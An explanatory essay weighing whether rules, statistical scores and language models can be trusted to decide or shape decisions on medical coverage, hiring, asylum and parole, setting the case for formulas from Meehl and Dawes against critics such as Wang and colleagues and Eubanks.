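# Can AI systems be trusted with decisions about medical care, jobs, immigration and parole?

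## What it means to give a system authority over a decision

A decision system is software whose output makes or influences a decision about a person, such as whether an insurer pays for an operation, an employer offers an interview, or a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Some of these systems are decades old and consist of a few written rules, while others are language models like those behind chatbots. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found over 60 percent of the US population lived in jurisdictions that used risk scores in pretrial decisions. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes growing use of AI to review health insurance claims. *Medicare's AI Experiment* (Hongo, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the US government began using AI to evaluate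 requests for certain procedures under Medicare, its insurance program for older and disabled people.

Such a decision usually involves three parties. The affected person is the patient, applicant, migrant or prisoner whose case it is. The deployer is the insurer, employer or agency that uses the system. The vendor is the company that builds it or runs it for the deployer, as Workday does with hiring software. The affected person usually neither chooses the system nor pays for it, though a patient does pay premiums to the insurer. Liu and colleagues define the users of these systems as institutions, and say the people decided about "can only respond, appeal, or contest". A prisoner cannot switch parole boards the way a customer can switch phones. Any market pressure on the vendor therefore comes from the deployer, which may not know much about the system either. Agencies without the data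 or staff to build a model often buy one, and the vendor's performance figures usually come from a different population.

### Rules, scores and language models

The simplest decision systems apply fixed rules. People write down the criteria, such as the minimum qualifications for a job, and programmers turn them into code. The software does not learn from data. The translation into code is the weak point, because programmers may end up making policy themselves where the written policy is vague, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning.

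An algorithm produces a statistical score by finding which features in records of past cases occurred together with some outcome, then weighting those features to predict the outcome in new cases. The score is a number or a category such as "moderate risk". Some algorithms instead predict what a human would have decided. A program that learns to grade essays from teachers' marks, for example, can smooth out inconsistencies between teachers, but it can also preserve any prejudice they shared. Both kinds of score describe a group. If 40 of every 100 people with a given score reoffend, the algorithm cannot identify which 40, as experts explained to ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom.

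A language model takes in text and produces text. Its vendor trains it on very large amounts of writing, and the deployer steers it with written instructions, called a prompt. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), the UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews and has refused to disclose the prompt. The briefing calls for the tool's suspension. An outsider with access can check a rule by reading it, or a score by comparing it with what later happened, but to check a summary, someone has to read it against the original.

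### How much authority

A simple system can have considerable power over people. iTutorGroup hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law, the company programmed its software to reject older applicants automatically, with no human making the decision, and more than 200 people lost their chance at a job that way. The software rejected women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over, HR Dive reported from the agency's complaint. One applicant who was rejected immediately reapplied about a day later, changing only the birth date to a more recent one, and was offered an interview. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and agreed to pay $365,000 to settle.

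A system that doesn't make the final decision can have nearly as much power as one that does, if its output determines whether a person ever sees the case. ProPublica found that in Louisiana, only prisoners with a low-risk score may now go before the parole board. The board still decides whom to release, but people with higher scores never reach it.

Other systems make recommendations. A hospital's sepsis tool scans patient data for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening condition, and alerts the staff, who decide whether to treat. The clinician formally keeps full authority, but the tool's authority in practice depends on how often people depart from its advice, which varies a good deal. In an employment-services pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, software suggested which program would suit each jobseeker, and caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions.

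A system that only summarises the file a human reads has, on paper, the least authority. A Home Office tool, for example, condenses asylum interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared 334 cases in which caseworkers had the tool with 95 in which they did not. Reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes less with the tool, or about a third less time, and a sample of decisions showed similar quality in both groups. But specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete, so the finding on quality applies only to summaries that had passed this check.

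The tool went into full use in April 2026. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, stated that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers are not required to check the summary against its source, and that a summary that omits a fact has already shaped what the caseworker sees. Both descriptions of the rules could be correct. The time saving is awkward for the Home Office because it comes from spending less time reading the transcript, although users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher.

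Lawmakers and courts have set different thresholds for when a system has authority over a decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose main duties begin in January 2027, covers software that materially influences a decision, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. It excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. In 2023, the European Union's highest court went further on scores in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a score can itself be the automated decision if the bank draws "strongly" on it, even though the bank formally grants or refuses the loan. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, examines the "strongly" condition.

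The US government's personnel office, OPM, asks in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for a federal hiring decision. Human oversight alone does not take a tool out of the high-impact category; the official must independently review the supporting data and logic. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, accuses the US Department of Homeland Security of avoiding a high-risk label for its tools by pointing to a human reviewer. The European court's approach seems the most informative of these because it depends on what happens to the person when the score changes, regardless of who formally makes the decision.

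### Two kinds of error

Every predictive score has a target, the measurable quantity that it predicts. The target is rarely exactly what the deployer cares about. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use, is supposed to capture the risk of releasing a defendant, but *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists its target as re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court. To turn a score into a decision, the deployer also needs a threshold, the score at which the outcome changes.

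Suppose a court scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to miss a hearing, and keeps everyone who scores at or above a threshold in jail until trial. Suppose also that of 1,000 defendants, 200 would miss the hearing if released and 800 would attend.

| Threshold for detention | Detained, would have missed the hearing | Detained, would have come (false positives) | Released, misses the hearing (false negatives) | Released, comes |
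|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 170 | 320 | 30 | 480 |
| 6 or more | 120 | 120 | 80 | 680 |
| 8 or more | 60 | 30 | 140 | 770 |

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in this field in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. The word "positive" can confuse newcomers, because it means only that the system flagged someone. A false positive is a person wrongly flagged, and a false negative is a person wrongly cleared.

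Lowering the threshold from 6 to 4 cuts missed hearings from 80 to 30 but raises the number of people jailed needlessly from 120 to 320, which is four more needless detentions for every missed hearing avoided. Raising it from 6 to 8 spares 90 people a needless detention but adds 60 missed hearings. A better score could reduce both errors, but moving the threshold without changing the scores reduces one only by increasing the other. How many needless detentions a court should accept to avoid one missed hearing is a value judgment that cannot be derived from the data.

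The two errors also harm different people. A false positive harms the defendant, who may lose a job over it, while a false negative harms the court and the witnesses. When an insurer's system screens for unnecessary treatments, a false positive leaves a patient without needed care, and a false negative costs the insurer money, which other policyholders may eventually pay. With the sepsis alert, by contrast, a false negative harms the patient, and false positives mostly burden staff, who may start to ignore the alerts.

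A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. At a threshold of 6, the invented court gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, but so would a court that released everybody. Real courts also can't count their needless detentions, because a defendant in jail has no chance to show up voluntarily. The 120 in the table can be counted only because the table is invented. Courts do record missed hearings, so an official who adjusts the threshold from experience will mostly be reacting to those.

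Thresholds also tend to work poorly outside the places whose data were used to set them. The Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places using it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people.

### Three tests of trust

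The people affected by a system can trust it to serve them only if it is accurate, it has the right goal, and someone finds and corrects its errors. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

The sepsis tool sold by Epic, a large US maker of hospital software, had an aim that patients share, but its accuracy was poor. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC measures how well a score ranks true cases above the rest, with 0.5 no better than chance and 1 perfect. Wang and colleagues report that an outside study in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63. According to Liu and colleagues, the tool missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalised patients.

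ImpactPro, a tool from the health company Optum, shows the opposite failure. Health systems used it to choose patients for a program of extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients tended to cost less than equally sick patients of other races, partly because they received less care, so even a good prediction of costs understated their needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues established this in a well-known study, which people usually describe as a case of a badly chosen proxy. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan suggest that the health system may have wanted to reduce costs, in which case the target suited its purpose and the objection is to the goal. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, want developers to consider whether the predictive task is legitimate, and whether the data suit it,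 as part of deciding whether to build the system. This helps with a bad proxy, but it is less clear what it does when the deployer's goal is the problem.

Even software that applies a sensible rule faithfully can go wrong if nobody can correct it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a system that assessed sick people for a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. A human decider would have noticed the problem at once, but the form had no place to record the amputation. Correction can also make up for some inaccuracy, provided that people know there is something to correct. The iTutorGroup applicant had to run a test on the company to find out. According to Alsherif and Deen, asylum applicants in Britain do not learn that the Home Office used AI in their case and cannot see or correct the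 summary of their own interview.

None of these tests requires that affected people get what they want. Judges have to weigh a defendant's freedom against public safety, and the other people who pay into a patient's insurance scheme have a legitimate interest in not funding treatment that does no good. An affected person can still fairly ask that a refusal rest on true facts and on a reason the deployer would be willing to state openly, and that someone with the power to change the decision review it.

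People who accept all of this still disagree about how much to delegate. Defenders of delegation argue that formulas are more consistent than officials and easier to check. Critics argue that the systems serve the interests of whoever deploys them, and Wang and colleagues would presume predictive systems illegitimate until their developers justify them. Advocates of fair procedure argue that people have a right to a human decision, or at least a real hearing, however accurate the system is.

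## The case for delegating: formulas are more consistent and easier to check than officials

People who want to give decision systems more authority start with evidence older than computers. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that prison psychiatrists had predicted success slightly better than the count but failure much worse, and had made no clear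 prediction for a sizable share of the men.

### Meehl's argument

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a fixed rule or an expert makes better predictions when both combine the same facts about a person. A formula can use a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn just as it can use a test score. In the 20 or so studies that existed by then, the rule matched or beat the expert every time.

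A later count by Grove covered 136 studies of medical and behavioural predictions. The formula was more accurate in 64 of them by a clear margin, equivalent to being right 60 percent of the time instead of 50. The two roughly tied in another 64, and the expert was more accurate in 8. In most of the studies the experts had extra information that the formula lacked, and neither training nor experience made much difference to their accuracy. Grove and Meehl count the ties in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But that saving goes to the hospital, and a patient has no reason to care about it unless the formula is also faster, fairer or easier to challenge.

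Meehl raised the standard objection to formulas, which is that they can miss unusual facts. Suppose a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this week he has broken his leg. A person would notice the broken leg, but the table has no entry for it. Meehl proposed recording how often an expert's exceptions turn out to be right, and ignoring the exceptions of an expert who does worse than the table.

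Recht argues that this way of scoring forecasts nearly guarantees the result. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people with identical records reoffend, and that the penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome, counting reoffending as 1 and not reoffending as 0. Forecasting 0.4 for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.24. Forecasting 0.3 or 0.5 gives 0.25, and no single number does better than 0.4. So if forecasts are judged only on average, and people with identical records must get identical forecasts, the best forecast is the group's rate, which statistical methods are designed to estimate. The proof doesn't cover an expert who sees something outside the record, such as the broken leg. There, the case for formulas rests on the studies, in which experts with extra information still seldom beat them.

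### Why crude formulas do well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and at reading them, but bad at combining them. He cited a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, recording specific features of each biopsy and rating its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

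The formula doesn't even need good weights. Dawes and a colleague compared human judges with several kinds of formula, including some whose weights were random except that each fact counted in the right direction. The table shows correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| What they predicted | Human judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
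|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

A small calculation shows why the weights matter so little. Two unrelated facts, X and Y, measured on a common scale, can be combined as X + 2Y or as 2X + Y. The first formula gives Y twice the weight of X, and the second does the reverse. Their results still correlate at 0.8, and more strongly if X and Y tend to rise together, so the two formulas will rank most people in a similar order.

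These correlations are low, as Dawes acknowledged. When a dean objected that doubling a correlation of 0.2 was still doubling nothing, Dawes replied that much of life is unpredictable, and that a formula's weakness is no evidence that a person would do better. His reply seems right as an argument about which method to use, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a prediction this weak should keep someone in prison at all.

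### The lottery of who decides

The formulas that imitated each judge also beat the judge, although they contained nothing the judge didn't know. People apply their own standards unevenly, while a formula applies them the same way every time. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unevenness noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgments that ought to agree. *Wherever you look at human judgements, you are likely to find noise* (2021), an excerpt from their book published by Marketplace, describes a study of US asylum cases assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. Kahneman called the gap a scandal in Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*. In a 1981 study mentioned on a University of Chicago podcast, about 200 judges read the same 16 invented cases and all agreed on whether to impose prison in only three.

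People also judge the same thing differently from one day to the next. Software developers who estimated the same task on two different days gave figures that differed by 71 percent on average. Sunstein argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms eliminate noise and so prevent the unequal treatment that comes with it. This holds for fixed rules and scores, which return the same result for the same facts.

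Because the cases were assigned at random, weaker cases can't explain the gap between the two asylum judges. At least one of them must have been wrong very often, but we can't tell which from the figures. A formula could make decisions consistent by refusing 95 percent of all applicants. Consistency helps applicants most when the common standard is a good one, and we can't work out a good standard from the fact that judges disagree.

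If officials can override the formula whenever they like, outcomes again depend on which official handles the case. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that experts who saw a formula's answer and could adjust it did worse than the formula alone, though researchers had tested this in only a few settings. Grove and Meehl object to using both methods as a compromise, because if the formula favours admitting an applicant and the committee wants to reject her, the decision has to follow one or the other.

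### What an investigator can examine

A manager accused of discriminating may lie, or may not know why one applicant seemed better than another. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that software can leave much better evidence. In their account, a "trainer" program searches past employees' records for the facts that best predict some outcome, and produces a "screener" program that scores new applicants. People must first choose the outcome, the facts the trainer may use and the past cases it learns from. A police force that chooses arrests as the outcome will hire different officers from one that chooses rapport with residents.

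An investigator who has all this material can look up what the employer chose to predict and ask whether that was reasonable. She can also change one fact about an applicant and run the screener again. The rejected iTutorGroup applicant ran a similar test from outside by changing a birth date, and an investigator with access to the software could repeat it for every applicant. She can also train a new score on the same data. If hers is much more accurate than the employer's, the employer may have built a bad one on purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues admit that reading the code isn't enough for these checks, because someone has to run an algorithm to learn what it will do.

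The same material helps courts assess disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. US employers can defend such a practice by showing that the business needs it. If the employer uses a score, a court can estimate how much job performance the employer would lose by reducing the disparity, instead of relying on the employer's word.

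Algorithms can also help reveal systematic errors in human judgment. In a lecture published as *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein describes research comparing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they treated dangerous defendants as safe when the charge was minor and safe ones as dangerous when it was serious. Interviewing the judges would probably not have uncovered this error.

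### Speed, and the deciders who actually exist

Delegating decisions to software can also make them faster. Many insurers require prior authorization, which means they pay for a treatment only if they have approved it beforehand. When software approves a routine scan immediately, the patient is spared a wait, and the insurer bears the cost if the approval is a mistake. An instant refusal doesn't help the patient in this way, so speed is mostly a reason to automate approvals.

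An institution can also publish its formula so that people can judge their chances before they apply. The psychology department at the University of Oregon gave prospective graduate students its admissions formula, the minimum score, and the chance of admission at each score above it. Some people called this dehumanising. Dawes and colleagues thought it was more honest than letting people with no chance pay the application fee, and the number of fees paid fell.

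Defenders argue that AI systems should be compared with the officials who now make these decisions. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, point out that human decision-makers get tired, forget things, hold racial prejudices and reason in ways that are far from transparent. Pennsylvania's parole board in the late 1970s is an example. An interviewer rated each prisoner's prospects and made a recommendation, which the board followed in all but one of 743 decisions. Dawes and colleagues report that the interviewers' ratings were almost unrelated to how people behaved in their first year on parole, with correlations no higher than 0.06. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22. That is still a weak correlation, and both figures exclude the people the board kept in prison. Even so, prisoners before that board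 were hardly getting the careful individual judgment that critics of formulas want to protect.

Dawes concluded from such comparisons that if adding up a few numbers judges people more accurately than an interview does, insisting on the interview is "cheating the people we serve".

### What defenders concede, and what they ask for

Few of these writers think algorithms are safe by default. Sunstein admits in the lecture that even the better ones are usually not spectacularly better than people, and that they can't predict what will happen in an individual case. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that a system can reproduce past discrimination through its data or its target. A bad target also does harm faster in software, because a formula can affect every claim an insurer receives from the day it goes live, while a claims reviewer with a mistaken idea of medical need affects one caseload. Optum's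 ImpactPro, which used healthcare costs as a proxy for need, ranked patients in many health systems at once.

Kleinberg and colleagues want to regulate the people who build the systems. The law would require companies to store an algorithm's training data and other components, and to make them available for examination and experiment. They expect this to be affordable, and note that after the 2008 financial crisis US law required firms to record every transaction in the enormous market for swaps, a type of financial contract. Coglianese and Lai want agencies to proceed case by case and adopt a system only where it demonstrably improves on what they have. Sunstein would apply a cost-benefit test, according to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023). Such a test protects the people affected by a system only if whoever runs it counts the costs to those people.

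One objection is that this inspection can't happen if the deployer keeps the system secret, as the Home Office has done with the prompt for its asylum tool. Kleinberg and colleagues largely agree. They warn of "broken procurement", in which an agency buys a system from a company that won't reveal how it works, then can't afford to keep it up to date. Without safeguards, they write, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They answer that a legislature can require a company to open its files, while no law can reveal what a manager was thinking.

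That argument supports disclosure laws, but it gives little reason to trust a system that is secret today. Courts can order disclosure, including from insurers, but only after someone suspects enough to sue. Until then, outsiders can only submit matched applications and compare the results, as researchers already do with human recruiters. In one well-known experiment, résumés with typically African-American names got fewer replies than similar ones with common white names. A secret hiring system is therefore only a little easier to check than a recruiter, because its answers are more consistent. A prisoner with a secret risk score is worse off, because nobody can test a parole board by submitting a matched, fictitious prisoner.

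### The facts the case depends on

Meehl's evidence covers decisions that have a short list of possible outcomes and rely on facts a machine can process. Parole decisions fit that description fairly well, but deciding what care a patient with several illnesses needs may not. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

The case for delegating also depends on the formula outperforming the particular officials it would replace, on the people those officials see, and continuing to do so. Grove and Meehl argue that a formula usually still works in a new clinic, and that a few hundred cases are enough to check whether it does. Recht worries more about formulas becoming outdated, noting that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years.

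The case for delegating holds only if the formula predicts something close to what the decision should be based on, since predicting the wrong thing better than officials do doesn't help the people being judged. Someone outside the organization using the formula also needs access to the records and a reason to check them. The formulas that Meehl and Dawes defended were short enough to print, and Dawes's department told applicants the formula it used to assess them. An insurer that buys its software from a vendor may be unable to disclose its formula even if it wants to.

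## The case against: the systems serve whoever deploys them

Critics of decision systems are concerned with deployers such as insurers and immigration agencies, rather than the psychology department that printed its admissions formula. These organisations choose what their software predicts, where to set the threshold and how much to tell the person affected, and critics expect them to choose in their own favour. Some critics argue that predictive systems don't deliver what their makers promise. Others would object even if the systems did, because of who uses them on whom.

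### Seven recurring flaws

Wang and colleagues make the most systematic case about broken promises. Their argument covers only what they call predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. This excludes fixed rules and software that imitates human decision-makers, but it includes a college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades. Officials like the method partly because they can avoid arguing about who deserves a place.

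The authors collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, the hiring platform HireVue, and a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to help decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. The paper lists seven flaws: intervention versus prediction, target-construct mismatch, distribution shifts, limits to prediction, disparate performance, lack of contestability, and Goodhart's law.

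"Intervention versus prediction" is the problem that people can predict an outcome correctly and still not know what to do about it. Software may correctly flag two students as likely to drop out, one who is failing her courses and one who is moving to another city, but tutoring will help only the first. The decision can also change the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend, so a high risk score that leads to higher bail can help cause the reoffending it predicted. A court that asks only who will miss a hearing may also never ask why, even though reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed hearings.

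COMPAS predicts arrests rather than crimes, and heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods inflates arrests there. Even a system that predicts the right outcome can go wrong when the population changes, because past decisions shaped the records it learned from. One program for predicting hospital readmission learned that asthma patients were at low risk, which was true only because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the score might have stopped doing so. Some outcomes are also hard to predict by any method. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant and did about as well as a formula using two.

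Unequal errors between groups are harder to remove than they look. Suppose a "high" score means a 60 percent chance of rearrest and a "low" score a 20 percent chance, and that this holds for two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people score high, and in group B, 200 do. Of the 600 people in group A who avoid rearrest, 200 (a third) had scored high. In group B, it is 80 of 720 (a ninth). A high score means the same chance of rearrest in both groups, yet among people who avoid rearrest, those in group A are three times as likely to have one. When rearrest rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can mean the same in both and also give them equal rates of false positives and of false negatives. Someone has to choose which inequality to accept, and Wang and colleagues find that vendors rarely explain their choice.

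People can challenge a score only if they can see the data and follow the explanation, and if the agency pays staff to hear them, which reduces the savings used to justify the system. In Allegheny County, a glitch miscalculated some families' scores, and the families couldn't object because they didn't know. Scores can also become less reliable when people try to influence them, since a measure stops working once people aim for it, an observation known as Goodhart's law. For example, COMPAS draws on a questionnaire that asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most can guess which answer will help them.

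Wang and colleagues report some evidence of every flaw in all eight systems, but the evidence is partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of flaw and system. They attribute this to secretive vendors and a lack of research. Their explanation is plausible, but the claim that the flaws are universal still rests heavily on a few well-studied tools.

### Who has to justify what

Wang and colleagues conclude that these flaws make the systems illegitimate. Their argument adds only a modest premise, that the public has put up with these systems because their makers promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. If the promises fail, an agency that uses such a system is exercising power that nobody agreed to give it. The flaws arise from the way developers build these systems, so a new one will probably share them. Its developer should have to show otherwise before anyone uses it. At present,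 campaigners have to prove harm one system at a time, usually after it has happened.

In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say instead that it fails on its own terms. The later wording fits the evidence better, because the paper mostly compares the systems with their vendors' promises and only occasionally with human judgment. A system could fall short of all those promises and still predict more accurately than the Pennsylvania parole interviewers. Human judgment also shares some of the systems' flaws, since officials don't know how the applicants they rejected would have done, and defendants try to make a good impression on judges.

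The presumption can be overcome. Wang and colleagues would require little justification from a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday, and much more from a court, since a defendant can't take the case elsewhere. They also suggest simple rules as replacements. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US officials gave them to groups such as health workers and older people instead of ranking individuals by predicted risk of death. People could understand the order, argue about it and plan around it. For scarce goods such as college places, Wang and colleagues suggest drawing lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they doubt this would suit bail. They seem closer here to Dawes and his printed formula than to anyone who wants officials to decide by intuition.

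### The argument from power

Software that follows simple rules can also do great damage. Indiana's welfare software made no predictions, so it falls outside the category that Wang and colleagues criticize. It is a central case in *Automating Inequality* (Macmillan, 2018), by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. The state hired IBM to automate the work of most of its caseworkers, then denied a million applications for healthcare, food stamps and cash benefits in three years. Some of those denials must have been correct, but the software recorded any mistake, including its own, as the applicant's "failure to cooperate".

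New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse* (2018) recounts what happened to Omega Young, who relied on Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. She told a call centre that chemotherapy would keep her from an appointment to renew her benefits. The message never reached the software, and she lost her food stamps, healthcare and transport to treatment. She died the day before she won her appeal in March 2009.

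Critics call this shifting the burden of proof. Once the software had recorded a refusal to cooperate, Young, who was having cancer treatment, had to show that she wasn't at fault, instead of Indiana having to show that she was ineligible. Something similar happened in Arkansas when a new assessment system found 30 percent of the people in a home-care program ineligible. According to TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, many of them lost their care immediately, before they could appeal.

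Eubanks thinks such systems reach poor people early because officials expect little scrutiny there. In a review for Jotwell, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet quotes Eubanks's description of public assistance as a "low rights environment" and her warning that everyone else will eventually face the same tools. Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy advocate interviewed in EFF's *The End of Trust* (2019), makes a similar point about surveillance. He describes a program that logged calls from the US to Latin America as a precursor to the mass collection of phone records, "arguably beta tested on American immigrants". The pattern has exceptions, since lenders and employers already score people of every income.

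TechTonic Justice's 2024 report *Inescapable AI* estimates that AI decides some basic part of life for essentially all 92 million low-income people in the United States. It defines AI broadly and counts everyone exposed to it, so the figure measures how many people the systems reach but is weak evidence of how many they harm.

Immigrant-rights groups apply the argument to the Department of Homeland Security. Mao, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Deportation*, describe a tool that searches asylum applications for wording that also appears in other people's applications, which the department treats as a sign of fraud. They found no procedure for telling applicants that the tool had counted against them, and no way to opt out or seek redress. Two honest applicants might share phrases because they used the same interpreter, but they can't explain this if they don't know about the match.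 Hendrix (2026), in *How to Apply the Tyrant Test to Technology*, reports that the department listed more than 200 AI uses in January 2026, including those still in development, almost 40 percent more than in July 2025.

### Inaccurate, aimed at the wrong thing, or wrong by any means

Critics often treat three complaints as one, and Allegheny County's tool has drawn all three. One is that its scores are inaccurate. Its developers once compared its accuracy to a mammogram's, but Wang and colleagues report that the developers later found their original estimates too optimistic. Better data and outside testing could settle this complaint.

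Another complaint is that the tool predicts the wrong thing. Nobody can count how many children suffer maltreatment, so the tool predicts whether someone will report the family again and whether the child will go into foster care. A neighbour with a grudge can file a report. County records do not include therapy that families pay for privately, while a quarter of the tool's variables are direct measures of poverty, such as receiving food stamps, as Tushnet notes in Jotwell. Parents felt that the system "confused parenting while poor with poor parenting", Eubanks recalled in Harvard Law School's *Algorithms and their unintended consequences for the poor*. More accurate predictions of who gets reported would not help them. The staff who screened calls had the opposite worry, that the tool would miss children in danger.

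Some critics object to the policy itself, and would rather the county gave poor families material help than investigated them. No score would meet that objection, and neither would going back to caseworkers. Mao and colleagues object to deportation in the same way, calling it a "fundamentally violent mission" and arguing that the software furthers it however accurate it is. TechTonic Justice observes that even software free of error and bias often has a purpose that hurts poor people, such as cutting benefits. Anyone who considers immigration enforcement or limits on benefits legitimate would have to distrust the software for one of the other reasons critics give. Wang and colleagues deliberately omit these objections to policy, because officials can dismiss them as beyond their control.

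### What software adds

Officials who don't use software also serve their employers, and some are harsh or arbitrary. Mao and colleagues themselves report that judges in parts of Texas and Georgia deny more than 95 percent of asylum claims, and that some deny every one. Pacific Standard's *How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor* says Eubanks doesn't always make clear technology's role in her stories. Eubanks herself has said that nothing inherent in automation harms the poor.

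The clearest difference between human and automated decisions is scale. In *AI Means ‘Oh No’ for Low-Income Americans*, De Liban (2025) estimates that a biased caseworker or landlord can affect a few hundred people. In Michigan, an automated system falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

Software also makes refusals cheaper. An agency that wants its caseworkers to turn more people away has to instruct them and pay for their time on each case. Once the software is running, another refusal costs the agency almost nothing, and the agency saves money on every wrongful refusal that nobody challenges. The person refused still has to find the time, and perhaps a lawyer, to fight the decision.

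Scale can also help the people affected, because it is easier to challenge one rule that has wronged thousands in a single lawsuit than thousands of separate mistakes by officials. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm for setting hours of home care, and about 4,000 disabled people had their care cut. PBS's *Arkansas Lawyer on Medicaid Work Requirements* (2025) recounts how De Liban, then a legal aid lawyer and later the founder of TechTonic Justice, successfully sued the state on behalf of three of them.

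Responsibility is harder to assign when one organisation has the expertise and another makes the decision. In IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Brant Fries, a researcher behind the Arkansas algorithm, defends it as a research-backed way to allocate care. He says state officials ignored his advice about introducing it, and calls what they did "really stupid". He may well be right, but a patient who has lost hours of care faces a designer who blames the rollout and a state that, in De Liban's account, passes off the cuts as an objective finding of need.

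### Would better targets and incentives cure the fault?

Defenders reply that people can correct a bad target. In an earlier paper, Kleinberg and other researchers argued that many public decisions need only a good prediction, as the decision to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain. One of their examples was hip and knee replacement under Medicare. If the program predicted which patients would die within a year of surgery, it could give the operations planned for the riskiest tenth to healthier patients and avert 10,512 futile ones. Wang and colleagues answer that 38,533 of the patients made to wait would not have died within the year, nearly four for each futile operation averted, and that the model doesn't account for whether patients would accept the risk. Those numbers make the harm look greater than it is, since other patients would get the operations. The objection about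 patients' wishes is stronger, because some would accept a high risk of dying for a chance to walk without pain.

A better target would also leave the other flaws in place. An agency may have to run experiments and wait years to learn which decisions help. Wang and colleagues accept that developers can do this, and can use simpler models that people can challenge, but the result is no longer the cheap, ready-made product that vendors advertise. Eubanks likewise says that building these systems badly is "only cheaper and faster at first". This is a good reason not to buy a system because it is cheap, but it shouldn't deter an agency willing to pay for a good one.

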